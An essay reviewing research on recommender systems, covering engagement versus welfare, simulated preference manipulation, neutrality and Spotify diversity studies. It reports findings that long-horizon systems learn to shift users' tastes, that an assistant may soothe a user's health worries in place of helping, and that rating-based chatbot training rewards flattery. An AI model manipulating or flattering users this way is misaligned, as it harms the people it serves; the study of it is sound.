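A platform can harm its users in this way even if the people who run it want only to make users happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a guest at a party who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

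In their model, the user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a reflective side, called system 2. System 2 decides whether to visit the platform at all. After each video, system 1 may carry her straight on to the next. If it does not, system 2 decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value to system 2 of a video that still interests her.
- *W* is what she could gain by spending the same time on something else.
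- *q* is the chance, after each video, that she still has an interest in watching more.
- *p* is the chance that a video triggers the impulse to watch another, which the authors call its moreishness.

A visit has two phases. While she is interested, she gains *v* − *W* from each video, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. After that she gets nothing from watching and loses *W* each time, but cannot leave until the impulse fails. This second phase lasts for *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average. Adding the phases gives

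expected videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she foresees this and stays away. Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Videos on offer | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
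| As moreish as she will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions grow from five videos to eight in both the second and third rows. The user ends up three units better off in one case and three units worse off in the other, and the platform cannot tell which from session length. If the platform keeps making its videos more moreish, her sessions lengthen until she gets nothing out of visiting, and then she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero.

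Moreishness is not always bad, because videos that tempt system 1 may also be better for system 2. Suppose *v* rises by 0.08 for every increase of 0.1 in *p*. Starting from the first row, raising *p* to 0.5 then increases the net benefit from 5 to 6 and lengthens sessions from five videos to six. If the platform raises *p* further, to about 0.9, sessions reach almost fourteen videos and the net benefit disappears. A designer who had seen engagement and happiness rise together at first could not tell from the session data that happiness was now falling as engagement rose.

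The model is theoretical and does not show how often this happens on YouTube. Kleinberg and colleagues also take a side by counting system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. A defender of engagement could say that the part of her that wants one more video at midnight is also her, and that its enjoyment should count for something. That is a reasonable objection to ignoring system 1 altogether, but it does not justify using session length as a measure of benefit, because a person can go on watching without much enjoyment of any kind.

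Kleinberg and colleagues do not argue against pranks or for chess. On reflection (System 2), a user may want one hour of pranks and regret only the second. So someone who isn't a perfectionist, such as Bentham, could make the same criticism of engagement ranking.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) extends the model to examine what it would take for users to teach a feed to serve them better by refusing what they will regret. His example is someone who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the singer's music keeps her listening for twelve tracks at a time and calm music for four. If she always accepts calm music, then by his formula she must accept the singer less than a third of the time before an algorithm that maximises listening will play calm music instead. She gives up some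 pleasure now each time she refuses, so only users who look far enough ahead will find it worthwhile. The algorithm in effect trains the others to suit its own objective. Shirali finds that even the small effort of an extra click to signal dislike can greatly reduce the burden on users.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Evidence from a real feed is more mixed than the model might suggest. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

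The table gives the differences between the engagement-based and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
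| Readers' happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking picked, so the audit does not show that the ranking generally gave people what they disliked. For political tweets, however, people preferred the chronological feed by a little. If the answers followed a bell curve, a person comparing one political tweet from each feed would prefer the chronological one about 55 times in 100.

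Twitter's randomised experiments found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site than chronological order did. For politics, then, time spent and stated wishes seem to conflict. This counts against the simplest defence of engagement, that longer use shows people are getting what they want.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets she had said she most wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan material than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on her own side. Attacks on her opponents stayed at about the same level. So asking people what they want is not neutral in its effects either, and might leave them hearing less from people they disagree with.

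When the researchers favoured tweets less hostile to political opponents, but only among tweets a reader had rated equally, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing the reader more tweets from her own side. In Phillips-Brown's terms, a civic value complements the reader's preferences without overriding them. A believer in neutrality might well accept this, since citizens with very different ideals have reason to want less hostility between them.

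The study has several limits. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and the researchers could rearrange only about twenty tweets per person. Twitter's recommendations had already influenced whom participants followed, so the chronological feed did not show what they would have chosen without the algorithm. The study also asked for reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade. Milli and colleagues cite a large field experiment on Facebook and Instagram, also from 2023, that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on dislike of the other party after two weeks to three months. That experiment could not detect whether ranking changes what people post, which might affect everyone's feed.

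### Can a defender say what benefit is?

If watching time, star ratings and stated wishes can conflict, someone has to say which of them bears on a person's welfare. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems has no coherent answer. The usual view is that a system estimates people's preferences and uses them to recommend items that are good for them, which assumes that people are better off when their preferences are satisfied. Khosrowi and Beck say that researchers lack a clear account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and rely on economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

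Goodrow's late-night viewing suggests that he preferred random videos, but his later regret suggests that he preferred to learn a language. Designers who claim that their system satisfies his preferences need a reason to act on one of these preferences and discount the other.

A defender could answer that only informed preferences count. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends this kind of theory against the best-known objections from economics and the philosophy of science. One objection concerns "inner rational agents", the consistent selves that supposedly lie behind people's mistakes and whose real preferences we could discover. System 2 looks a lot like such a self, so a successful defence would help Kleinberg and colleagues too. It would not help a company that maximises watch time, because someone who clicks on a misleading thumbnail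 is not acting on an informed preference.

The defender might instead say that a rough measure is good enough. Doctors take temperatures without a complete theory of health, and almost anyone would rather have YouTube's recommendations than a random selection of videos. This is a good reply to the claim that recommenders are worthless. But a recommender is built to raise its own measure, whereas doctors do not try to make the thermometer read 37 by any means available. The more strongly a recommender is optimised, the more likely it is to find videos that raise the measure without helping anyone.

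The defender could also drop the claim about welfare and argue that YouTube, like a cinema, respects people by letting them choose. A cinema sells tickets without a theory of what makes its customers' lives go well, and nobody has to finish a YouTube video. But YouTube's viewers choose from a short list that the system has drawn up to maximise something, and the company cannot work out what that should be just by respecting their choices from the list.

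Surveys are a better measure than watching time because viewers at least give their own opinion. An article in Tech Policy Press objects that people can answer them without any critical self-reflection, especially when they constantly get requests for feedback. It proposes judging platforms by what the economist Amartya Sen calls capabilities, the things people are really able to do and be. This is close to Raz's concern with an adequate range of options, and has a similar drawback. Somebody would have to decide which capabilities matter, and a company that did so could no longer claim to leave that judgement to its users.

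*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It argues that when a recommender is unsure whether a suggestion would benefit someone, it should either make no suggestion or choose one that is less likely to leave her worse off. For a video site, that might mean not autoplaying another video late at night. The advice is sensible where a mistake matters a lot, such as one that sends someone across town for nothing, but in entertainment it favours whatever the person already likes. If she has only ever heard pop, the safest suggestion is more pop, and a system that never risked boring her for ten minutes would also keep her from finding out whether she could love a quartet.

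## A simulated recommender that moves its users' tastes

If a few quartets tonight would bore a listener at first but make her a keener listener next month, training that rewards a recommender for a whole month of listening will favour playing them. It will equally favour giving her any other taste that is easy to satisfy, whether or not she would be glad of it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users to study how such a system would change people's tastes and how a company might predict those changes before using it. Because the users were simulated, the results show what can happen under certain assumptions, but not how often it happens to people.

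### Users who come to like what they expect

In the simulation, tastes and items are both points on a circle. A user enjoys an item most when it is at the same angle as her taste, is indifferent to it when it is at a right angle, and dislikes it when it is on the opposite side. In each round, the recommender offers a mix of items and she picks one, usually near her taste. Her engagement is the cosine of the angle between her taste and the item she picks.

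Most users start near 130 degrees. The simulation makes users choose more consistently at some angles than at others, with a low peak in consistency at 80 degrees and a much higher one at 270. A user at 270 degrees rarely picks an item she dislikes, so the recommender gets more engagement from her.

Users' tastes can change after every round. Users expect the next mix to resemble the most common items in the last one, and they tend to move towards tastes that would make this expected mix more enjoyable. This rule adapts an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences and lean towards convenient ones. A recommender can therefore move a user's tastes around the circle by changing what she expects to see.

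A real company cannot observe tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories, each recording ten rounds of offers and picks. The model estimates a user's taste from her history and uses that estimate to predict her next pick, and training reduces its prediction errors. To test a new recommender, the researchers use the model in place of the user. In each round, the recommender offers a mix, the model predicts the user's pick, and that pick is added to the history used for the next estimate. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how the population's tastes would change.

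The forecast depends on an assumed rule for how tastes lead to picks, because different tastes can explain the same picks. The model still predicted tastes fairly well when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong rule, but its accuracy fell as they made the rule worse.

### Why planning ahead rewards changing people

Suppose a service offers two genres. A listener gets 0.6 units of enjoyment from every track in genre B, however often she hears it. She starts by getting 0.5 from genre A, but each play raises this by 0.05 until it reaches a cap of 0.9. These figures are invented. A service that looks only one track ahead will always play B, for a total of 6.0 over ten rounds. A service that maximises the total for all ten rounds will always play A:

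0.50 + 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.90 = 7.2

The total from playing A equals the total from playing B after five rounds and exceeds it in the sixth. The system can learn to change her taste without any engineer asking for it, because the change raises the total and training rewards whatever does that.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), for cases where a system can change somebody's taste once and irreversibly. If the changed person's long-run average engagement would be higher than the unchanged person's could ever be, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing her. The lasting gain eventually outweighs any one-time loss from making the change.

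Planning less far ahead rules out slow campaigns of this kind, but it encourages clickbait, which wins the next click and loses users' trust in the service. A system that plans only one click ahead doesn't account for that loss. According to Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

### How far did the simulated users move?

To say that a system has moved people's tastes, one needs a baseline, meaning the tastes they would otherwise have had. The 2022 study uses two. One is each user's starting tastes, and the other is the tastes she would have developed if a recommender had offered her items at random. The study calls shifts towards such baselines "safe", and measures how far a system departs from them as follows:

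distance = sum over all rounds of (engagement under the tastes the system produced − engagement with the same items under the baseline tastes)

In the invented example, ten rounds of A give the listener a total of 7.2 under her new tastes. The same tracks would have given her 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 under her starting tastes, so the distance is 2.2.

The researchers compared systems that planned one round ahead with systems that planned over many rounds. They also trained a penalised version of each to maximise actual engagement plus the engagement that the same items would have produced under each baseline. The table gives average totals per user.

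| System | Engagement | Under starting tastes | Under random-recommender tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by driving users' tastes towards 270 degrees. With their starting tastes, users would have got nothing from the items they ended up choosing. On the sum, the long-horizon system scored 35 per cent worse than the short-horizon one, which scored 40 per cent worse than the penalised long-horizon one.

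These percentages come from counting all three columns equally. On engagement alone, the long-horizon system beat the short-horizon one by 31 per cent. The penalised system predictably did best on the sum it was trained to maximise. Its engagement result is more informative, at 30 per cent below that of the unpenalised long-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a slight loss, but it might not be slight for a company that depends on advertising. They also say that they designed the simulated world so that a long-horizon system would gain by manipulating people, and that some real settings may offer no such gain.

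The table uses the simulated users' true tastes, which no company would know. The learned model estimated the long-horizon system's distance from the random baseline at about 3.5, when the true figure was 8.6. The model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but a company relying on it would have detected less than half of the shift.

### A listener who learns to love Bach

Now suppose genre A is Bach and a good teacher has chosen the ten pieces. As before, the listener's enjoyment rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the distance is 2.2. Both numbers would be the same if A were a style of jingle that the service could license cheaply. The formula includes how much she enjoys the music under each set of tastes, but not how she came to enjoy it or whether she is glad she did.

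Better data about her enjoyment would not fix this. The 2024 paper describes a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. According to the paper, the same mathematics can also describe influence that most people would welcome. We object to Bob's case because of facts about conspiracy theories and persuasion that the numbers don't include.

The distance also leaves out what the listener has stopped liking, because the formula includes only the items she chose. If her enjoyment of B fell to 0.1 while she was hearing A, the distance would still be 2.2. The formula penalises lasting changes more than brief ones, too. Ten more rounds of Bach at 0.9 would add another 4.0, so a lifelong love of Bach would score far worse than a brief craze for jingles.

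The measure makes more sense as an alarm than as a training penalty. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a company should investigate any large departure from the baselines, since their list of safe shifts is bound to be incomplete. An alarm that goes off for shifts towards both Bach and jingles is useful if somebody then looks at what happened. When a company builds the measure into training, as in the penalised systems, nobody checks which kind of shift occurred, and the training discourages both.

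### Two baselines, two ideas of neutrality

If users' starting tastes are the baseline, a neutral service leaves those tastes as it found them. This is close to neutrality of effect, and it fits the view that a listener's taste is none of the company's business. But people's tastes change anyway, and a service that held a listener to the tastes she had at thirteen would treat the normal changes of growing up as harm. The last service she used may also have shaped her starting tastes.

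Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate what might happen if assistants held people to their past. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of her values and pulls her towards it. Because the estimate partly reflects what she used to value, it lags behind her. If circumstances change steadily, and friends and chance make no difference, the equations imply that the assistant multiplies the gap between her values and her circumstances by

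1 + (strength of the pull ÷ speed at which the estimate updates)

With a strength of 0.2 and a speed of 0.1, she would be three times as far behind as she would without the assistant. In the simulation, this is a loss because some set of values is assumed to fit the circumstances best. That assumption is plausible for norms that help people cooperate. A neutralist would not grant that any taste in music fits best, so for tastes the result supports the weaker conclusion that a system can slow changes people would otherwise have made.

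Using a random recommender as the baseline reflects a different idea of neutrality, which allows tastes to change however they would have changed without anyone's plan. Ideally, the user would see the entire catalogue and decide for herself what to explore. Nobody can see everything, so Carroll and colleagues use random offers, which at least follow no strategy.

Random offers still affect tastes, and in the simulation they drew users towards the lower peak at 80 degrees. The effects also depend on what is in the catalogue. Suppose a random service plays the listener genre A half the time. Her enjoyment of A then rises by 0.025 a round on average, ten tracks of A are worth about 6.1 under the resulting tastes, and the distance for a service that plays only A falls from 2.2 to 1.1. That distance is only 0.2 if A fills nine-tenths of the catalogue and about 2.0 if it fills one-tenth. A company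 could therefore make heavy promotion of a cheap genre look almost natural by buying many tracks in that genre.

### Deferring to tastes one has helped to make

Both baselines measure the service against some version of the listener's tastes. The social theorist Jon Elster gave a reason to doubt that we should automatically defer to any existing tastes. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so a policy based on his wants would include no reason to give him any. Elster asked why people's wants should settle what is just when a lack of options may have shaped those wants. Such wants are now called adaptive preferences. The users in the 2022 simulation have them by design, since they come to like what they expect to get.

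Cass Sunstein made a related argument about law in "Preferences and Politics" (1991). What people want depends partly on existing legal rules and the options those rules make available. Economists call such preferences endogenous, because the system under study helps to produce them. So a government that claims only to respect its citizens' preferences is partly respecting the results of its own decisions. Roughly the same argument applies to a music service.

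1. What the service played in the past partly produced the listener's present taste.
2. If it had played other music, she would now want other music.
3. So the rule "play what she wants" cannot tell the service what to play in the first place, because more than one policy would create the wants that it then satisfies.
4. Deferring to her present taste favours whatever the service happened to promote earlier, and so is not neutral between genres.

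A neutralist can accept most of this. Every taste has causes, including parents, schools and friends, and if such causes disqualified a taste, no taste would deserve respect. The argument shows that deference helps some genres more than others, but so does any policy. Neutrality of justification requires only that nobody defend the policy by ranking ways of life, and recommending music because the listener likes it doesn't require such a ranking. The neutralist can say that if she acquired her taste unfairly, the service should tell her what it has been doing, give her a real chance to hear other things, and then accept whatever she prefers, none of which requires it to decide which taste she ought to have.

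This is a good reply for a government, because its citizens' tastes have many causes. It is much less convincing from a company that steered a listener towards A because A was cheap and now cites her fondness for A in its defence. She may really like A, but the company helped produce the evidence it relies on.

Repairing the process also requires standards. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether ambition or social pressure drives her. Some theorists propose to "launder" preferences by correcting them for bias or missing information, but someone must then decide what counts as full information, and people's choices cannot settle that. The neutralist can correctly answer that a rule against deceiving listeners doesn't depend on whether Bach is better than pop. Other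 standards are harder to keep neutral. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, suggest that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. A rule that counted only what people want after calm reflection would exclude those preferences.

Franklin and colleagues also report a test from the philosopher Ben Colburn that handles the Bach example fairly well. Colburn holds that influence interferes with autonomy when a person cannot correctly understand why she has a preference, because she was unaware of the process that caused it. Ordinary learning and deliberately training oneself to like something both pass this test. Ten lessons on Bach would pass if the listener knows that they are lessons, but the same ten pieces would fail if they were hidden in a feed that she believes is based on her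 taste, much as they would fail Raz's condition of independence.

### The earlier listener or the later one?

Even when a listener knows how her taste is changing, she may judge the change differently by her earlier taste than by her later one. The table applies three possible standards to the two-genre example.

| Whose tastes count | Ten rounds of A | Ten rounds of B |
|---|---|---|
| The listener's at the start | 5.0 | 6.0 |
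| The listener's in each round | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| The listener's at the end | 9.0 | 6.0 |

The listener's initial preferences favour B, while the other two standards favour A. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards. They find that each either permits influence that people might reasonably object to or is so restrictive that the system can do very little.

Scoring each round by users' tastes at the time favours changing those tastes whenever doing so raises the total score soon enough. Bob rates conspiracy material at −100 while he dislikes it and at 100 once exposure has made him like it. His score over three rounds is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does well by converting him. By his original tastes, the same three rounds would score −300.

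Judging by people's final tastes is even more permissive, because it ignores what they thought along the way. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up eating badly but content. The paper finds a similar problem in the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings. People rate an answer after reading it, so training can reward flattery that wins them over.

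Holding the system to a person's starting tastes is not necessarily safer. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves his starting tastes will pull him back to conspiracy theories whenever he begins to doubt them. This standard also doesn't guarantee that tastes stay the same. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even after he becomes miserable.

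Richard Pettigrew, whose view Tomašev and colleagues summarise, proposes a compromise in which people weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves. In the table, A would win if the listener's final tastes got more than a quarter of the weight and her starting tastes got the rest. Pettigrew's compromise is sensible advice for someone planning her own life. It is less helpful to a company that can decide which future self she will have, because her later self will approve of whichever option the service plays.

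Carroll and colleagues propose a unanimity rule. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as the system doing nothing, judged by every set of tastes the person could come to have. This protects Bob, because the conversion is worse than doing nothing by his original tastes. For the listener, the result depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means silence, worth zero, both A and B pass and the rule doesn't choose between them. If it means continuing to play B as usual, the rule forbids A, because A scores 5.0 by her starting tastes and B scores 6.0. She would then never come to love Bach if the first few pieces gave her slightly less pleasure than her usual music.

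### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would let systems change people, within limits. They require that the person endorse the outcome by her later standards. Since a thoroughly manipulated person might endorse anything, they also propose "bounded influence", which limits the gap between a person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a baseline. The gap may not exceed a fixed cap at any moment, and the sum of the gaps over time may not exceed a fixed budget.

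Suppose the baseline is the listener's starting taste and the budget is 1.0. If the service plays only A, the gap grows by 0.05 a round, and the total reaches 0.75 after six rounds and 1.05 after seven. Even if the service stops playing A after five rounds, the gap of 0.25 counts in every later round for as long as she keeps the taste, and the total passes the budget in the eighth. To stay within the budget, the service would have to undo a taste that she may by then be glad to have. Counting only new changes would avoid this.

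Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any one time. It therefore treats a taste that took a year to form the same as one that took a weekend. This matters because someone whose taste moves slowly has more opportunity to notice and object. A limit on speed would need to compare each gap with the one before.

Their proposal handles the Bach case better than a fixed baseline does, because they let the baseline depend on the setting. For education, they suggest comparing a system with a human tutor. A good tutor would also have changed the listener's taste, so an app that teaches her Bach equally well would show almost no gap. But the result then depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A company can defend comparing its app with a tutor on neutral grounds if its reason is that she signed up for music lessons, but the reason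 is perfectionist if the company thinks she ought to know Bach.

### Evidence from real users

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Kanwal and Tran claim that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend, but they cite no study of this. The experiments they cite mostly concern emotions and politics. In one, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people and found a change in the emotions they expressed in their posts. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. That experiment removed the entire service, including messages from friends, so it cannot isolate the effect of the ranking.

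The evidence that AI systems can change opinions is stronger. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But people in those conversations could weigh the arguments they were given, whereas a playlist contains no argument for liking a genre.

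A 2013 study by Adomavicius and colleagues, which the 2022 paper cites, measured something closer to taste. In laboratory experiments, people rated television programmes and jokes higher after seeing a high predicted rating, and lower after seeing a low one. This suggests that a recommender can affect how much people say they like something, at least briefly. Psychologists have also found that choosing an option can make people value it more. According to Kanwal and Tran, this happens most when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, as a newcomer's taste in chamber music might be.

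None of these experiments gave people different recommenders for months and then tested, away from the service, what they had come to enjoy. A good study would also follow them after the recommender stopped. Elster thought that tastes people acquire by learning tend to last when their options change, while tastes that merely adapted to the old options tend to reverse. If a listener kept seeking out Bach after the service stopped playing it, that would be some evidence that she had learned to hear something in the music. If her interest faded within a few weeks, she had probably just got used to what was on offer.

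## Music streaming: variety and surprise as a middle course

A music service can aim for variety, mixing some unfamiliar songs into each listener's recommendations and letting her decide which she likes. This is a middle course between playing people more of the same and teaching them to like what the company's managers admire. To recommend a string quartet to a pop listener, the company has to judge only that it is different from a pop song, not that it is better. Spotify is a good case for testing whether variety is a neutral aim, because its researchers have published several large studies of how varied people's listening is and how recommendations affect it.

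### Putting a number on surprise

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) describes several qualities of recommendations that accuracy doesn't measure, including diversity, novelty and serendipity. An item is novel if the user has probably never seen it, and serendipitous if it pleasantly surprises her. The paper is about news, where a weather forecast is novel but not much of a surprise, while an old article can be a pleasant surprise if new events make it relevant again.

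A system can promote these qualities only if it can compute them. The table gives simple measures, in which similarity runs from 0 to 1 and relevance is how much the system predicts the listener will like a song.

| Quality | A simple formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of a list | Average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of songs | Three songs with similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 score 0.5 |
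| Novelty of a song | 1 − share of users who have played it | A song that 2% of users have played scores 0.98 |
| Serendipity of a song | Relevance × (1 − similarity to her usual music) | 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48 |

The last formula is only a forecast. To find out whether a song really was a pleasant surprise, the service has to ask the listener or guess from what she does next.

Suppose she has just heard one song and the service must choose between two candidates for the next. Song B has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9 to the song she has just heard. Song C has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2. A common way to trade relevance against variety is

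score = w × relevance − (1 − w) × similarity

where w is a weight between 0 and 1.

| Weight w | Score of B | Score of C | Next song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.325 | 0.36 | C |
| 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.52 | B |

The songs tie when w is about 0.74. Somebody has to choose w and justify the choice, as with the weights on finishing and saving a song.

One manager might set w at 0.7 because he expects listeners who hear more variety to keep their subscriptions. Another might think the listener has tastes that the service hasn't found yet. Both reasons are neutral between kinds of music. A third manager might believe that people with broad tastes live better, which is a perfectionist reason. The second and third managers would disagree openly only after the listener had skipped ten songs like C. The second would have learned what he wanted to know about her tastes, while the third might lower w and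 keep trying. When w is 0.7, the service goes back to B once its estimate of C's relevance falls below 0.55, but when w is 0.5, it keeps choosing C until the estimate falls below 0.15.

A company can also use data to set the balance. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a system, in use at Spotify since March 2025, that learns how to mix types of content, such as music and podcasts, as a user's situation changes. Its reward is short-term engagement, so it relies on the doubtful assumption that engagement measures benefit. Such a reward may also reduce variety. Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in a chapter of *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading*, compared four ways of recommending music on Spotify and found that their models satisfied users better but made recommendations less diverse. They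 concluded that designers have to include diversity explicitly, for example by making it part of the recommendation score.

### Why variety looks neutral

A streaming service can justify offering variety and surprise without ranking pop below chamber music. Variety gives a listener more to choose from, which Raz thinks is part of what autonomy requires, and she remains free to reject all of it. An occasional unfamiliar song is also an easy way to check whether her listening history reflects what she likes or only what the service offered her.

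Vrijenhoek and colleagues show that people can want variety for different reasons. They draw on work by the legal scholar Natali Helberger, who applies four theories of democracy to news recommenders. The last column of the table extends their scheme to music, which they do not discuss.

| Theory | What a news recommender should do | A musical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Follow the reader's interests and help her specialise | Take a jazz fan deeper into jazz |
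| Participatory | Give everyone the same topics, though not the same articles | Let everyone hear something of the country's main styles |
| Deliberative | Present many views on current issues in a measured tone | Play contrasting styles and explain them |
| Critical | Give prominence to marginalised voices, with emotion if need be | Promote musicians whom the industry overlooks |

The liberal model is the closest to neutrality and requires the least variety. A liberal news recommender should tell people about prominent issues, especially at election time, but otherwise it may show someone little besides cat videos and celebrity news if that is how she exercises her autonomy. Recommenders have greater duties under the other three models because citizens do too. A voter who never meets an opposing view may help choose a bad government for everyone. This reasoning is much weaker for music,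 since listening only to jazz does no such harm.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't consider any of the four models inherently better, and leave each media company to choose according to its mission. They also adopt the Council of Europe's view that diversity serves other values and is not a goal in itself. If they are right, a music service can't justify its choice of w just by saying that it aims for diversity, but also has to say which values that diversity serves.

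### Two studies at Spotify

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users over four weeks in July 2019. They used a map of songs with 40 dimensions, in which songs that people often put in the same playlists lie in similar directions. A listener's centre is the average position of everything she played, and

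score = average, over all her plays, of the cosine of the angle between the song and her centre

A specialist, whose songs lie close together, scores near 1, and a generalist scores lower. Someone who plays two songs at right angles to each other equally often scores 0.71. If she plays one nine times as often as the other, she scores 0.91.

For the vast majority of Spotify users, the music they chose themselves, by searching or playing from their own collections, was more varied than the music Spotify programmed for them. Users whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 tended to choose more of their music themselves and listen to less of what Spotify programmed.

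Generalists were also more likely to keep a subscription or take one out. Among the least active subscribers, specialists left within a year at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, and generalists at a rate 5 points above it. Among the most active users of the free service, extreme generalists subscribed at a rate 38 points above average, and extreme specialists 3 points above.

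Anderson and colleagues warn that these are associations. Keen music lovers may both explore widely and be willing to pay, in which case playing more variety to everyone else would not sell more subscriptions. People may also use playlists when they want more of the same and search when they want a change. The "programmed" category also included playlists compiled by human editors, so the study compared people's own choices with a mix of algorithmic and editorial ones.

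In April and May 2019, Spotify ran a randomised experiment, a method that avoids most of these problems, on 852,937 subscribers who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses the results. One group saw a shelf of ten podcasts that a neural network had picked using their music history. The other saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

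| Outcome over two weeks | Personalised shelf compared with popular shelf |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% |
| Variety of categories for each person who listened | −11.51% |
| Differences between listeners | +5.96% |

Personalisation therefore reduced the variety in each listener's podcasts and increased the differences between listeners. Holtz and colleagues call this a trade-off between engagement and diversity.

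Whether personalisation reduced variety depends on who is counted. With the personalised shelf, 36 per cent more people tried a podcast, so the listeners in the two groups were not quite comparable. Holtz and colleagues still estimate that variety fell among people who would have listened with either shelf. But if the average includes everyone in the experiment, and people who heard no podcasts count as having no variety, personalisation raised variety by 21 per cent.

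The trade-off does not seem inevitable either. *Semantic IDs for Music Recommendation* (2025) reports a 30-day test on ten million listeners to Pandora, an American streaming service. A new model recommended more varied music without significantly reducing the hours people listened. If that result is typical, services can often offer more variety at little commercial cost, and a company that does not cannot easily blame its listeners' preferences.

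### Which differences count?

All these results depend on how the researchers measured difference. Holtz and colleagues counted podcasts as different if their creators had tagged them with different categories, of which Spotify had thirteen. Their measure is Shannon entropy, which is zero when all of a person's listening falls in one category and rises as it spreads across more. One podcast, *World's Best Parents*, had four tags, so each stream of it counted as a quarter of a stream in each category. Someone who listened only to that podcast would score 1.39, while someone who alternated between a history of Rome and a series about volcanoes would score zero if both were tagged only as educational.

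Anderson and colleagues' map makes finer distinctions than a count of songs, since it can place a funk song and a Gregorian chant further apart than two Beatles songs. But those distances depend on which songs people put together in playlists. If people mostly put Haydn and Bartók quartets in the same study playlists, the map will place the two composers close together, although a lover of quartets may think they have little in common.

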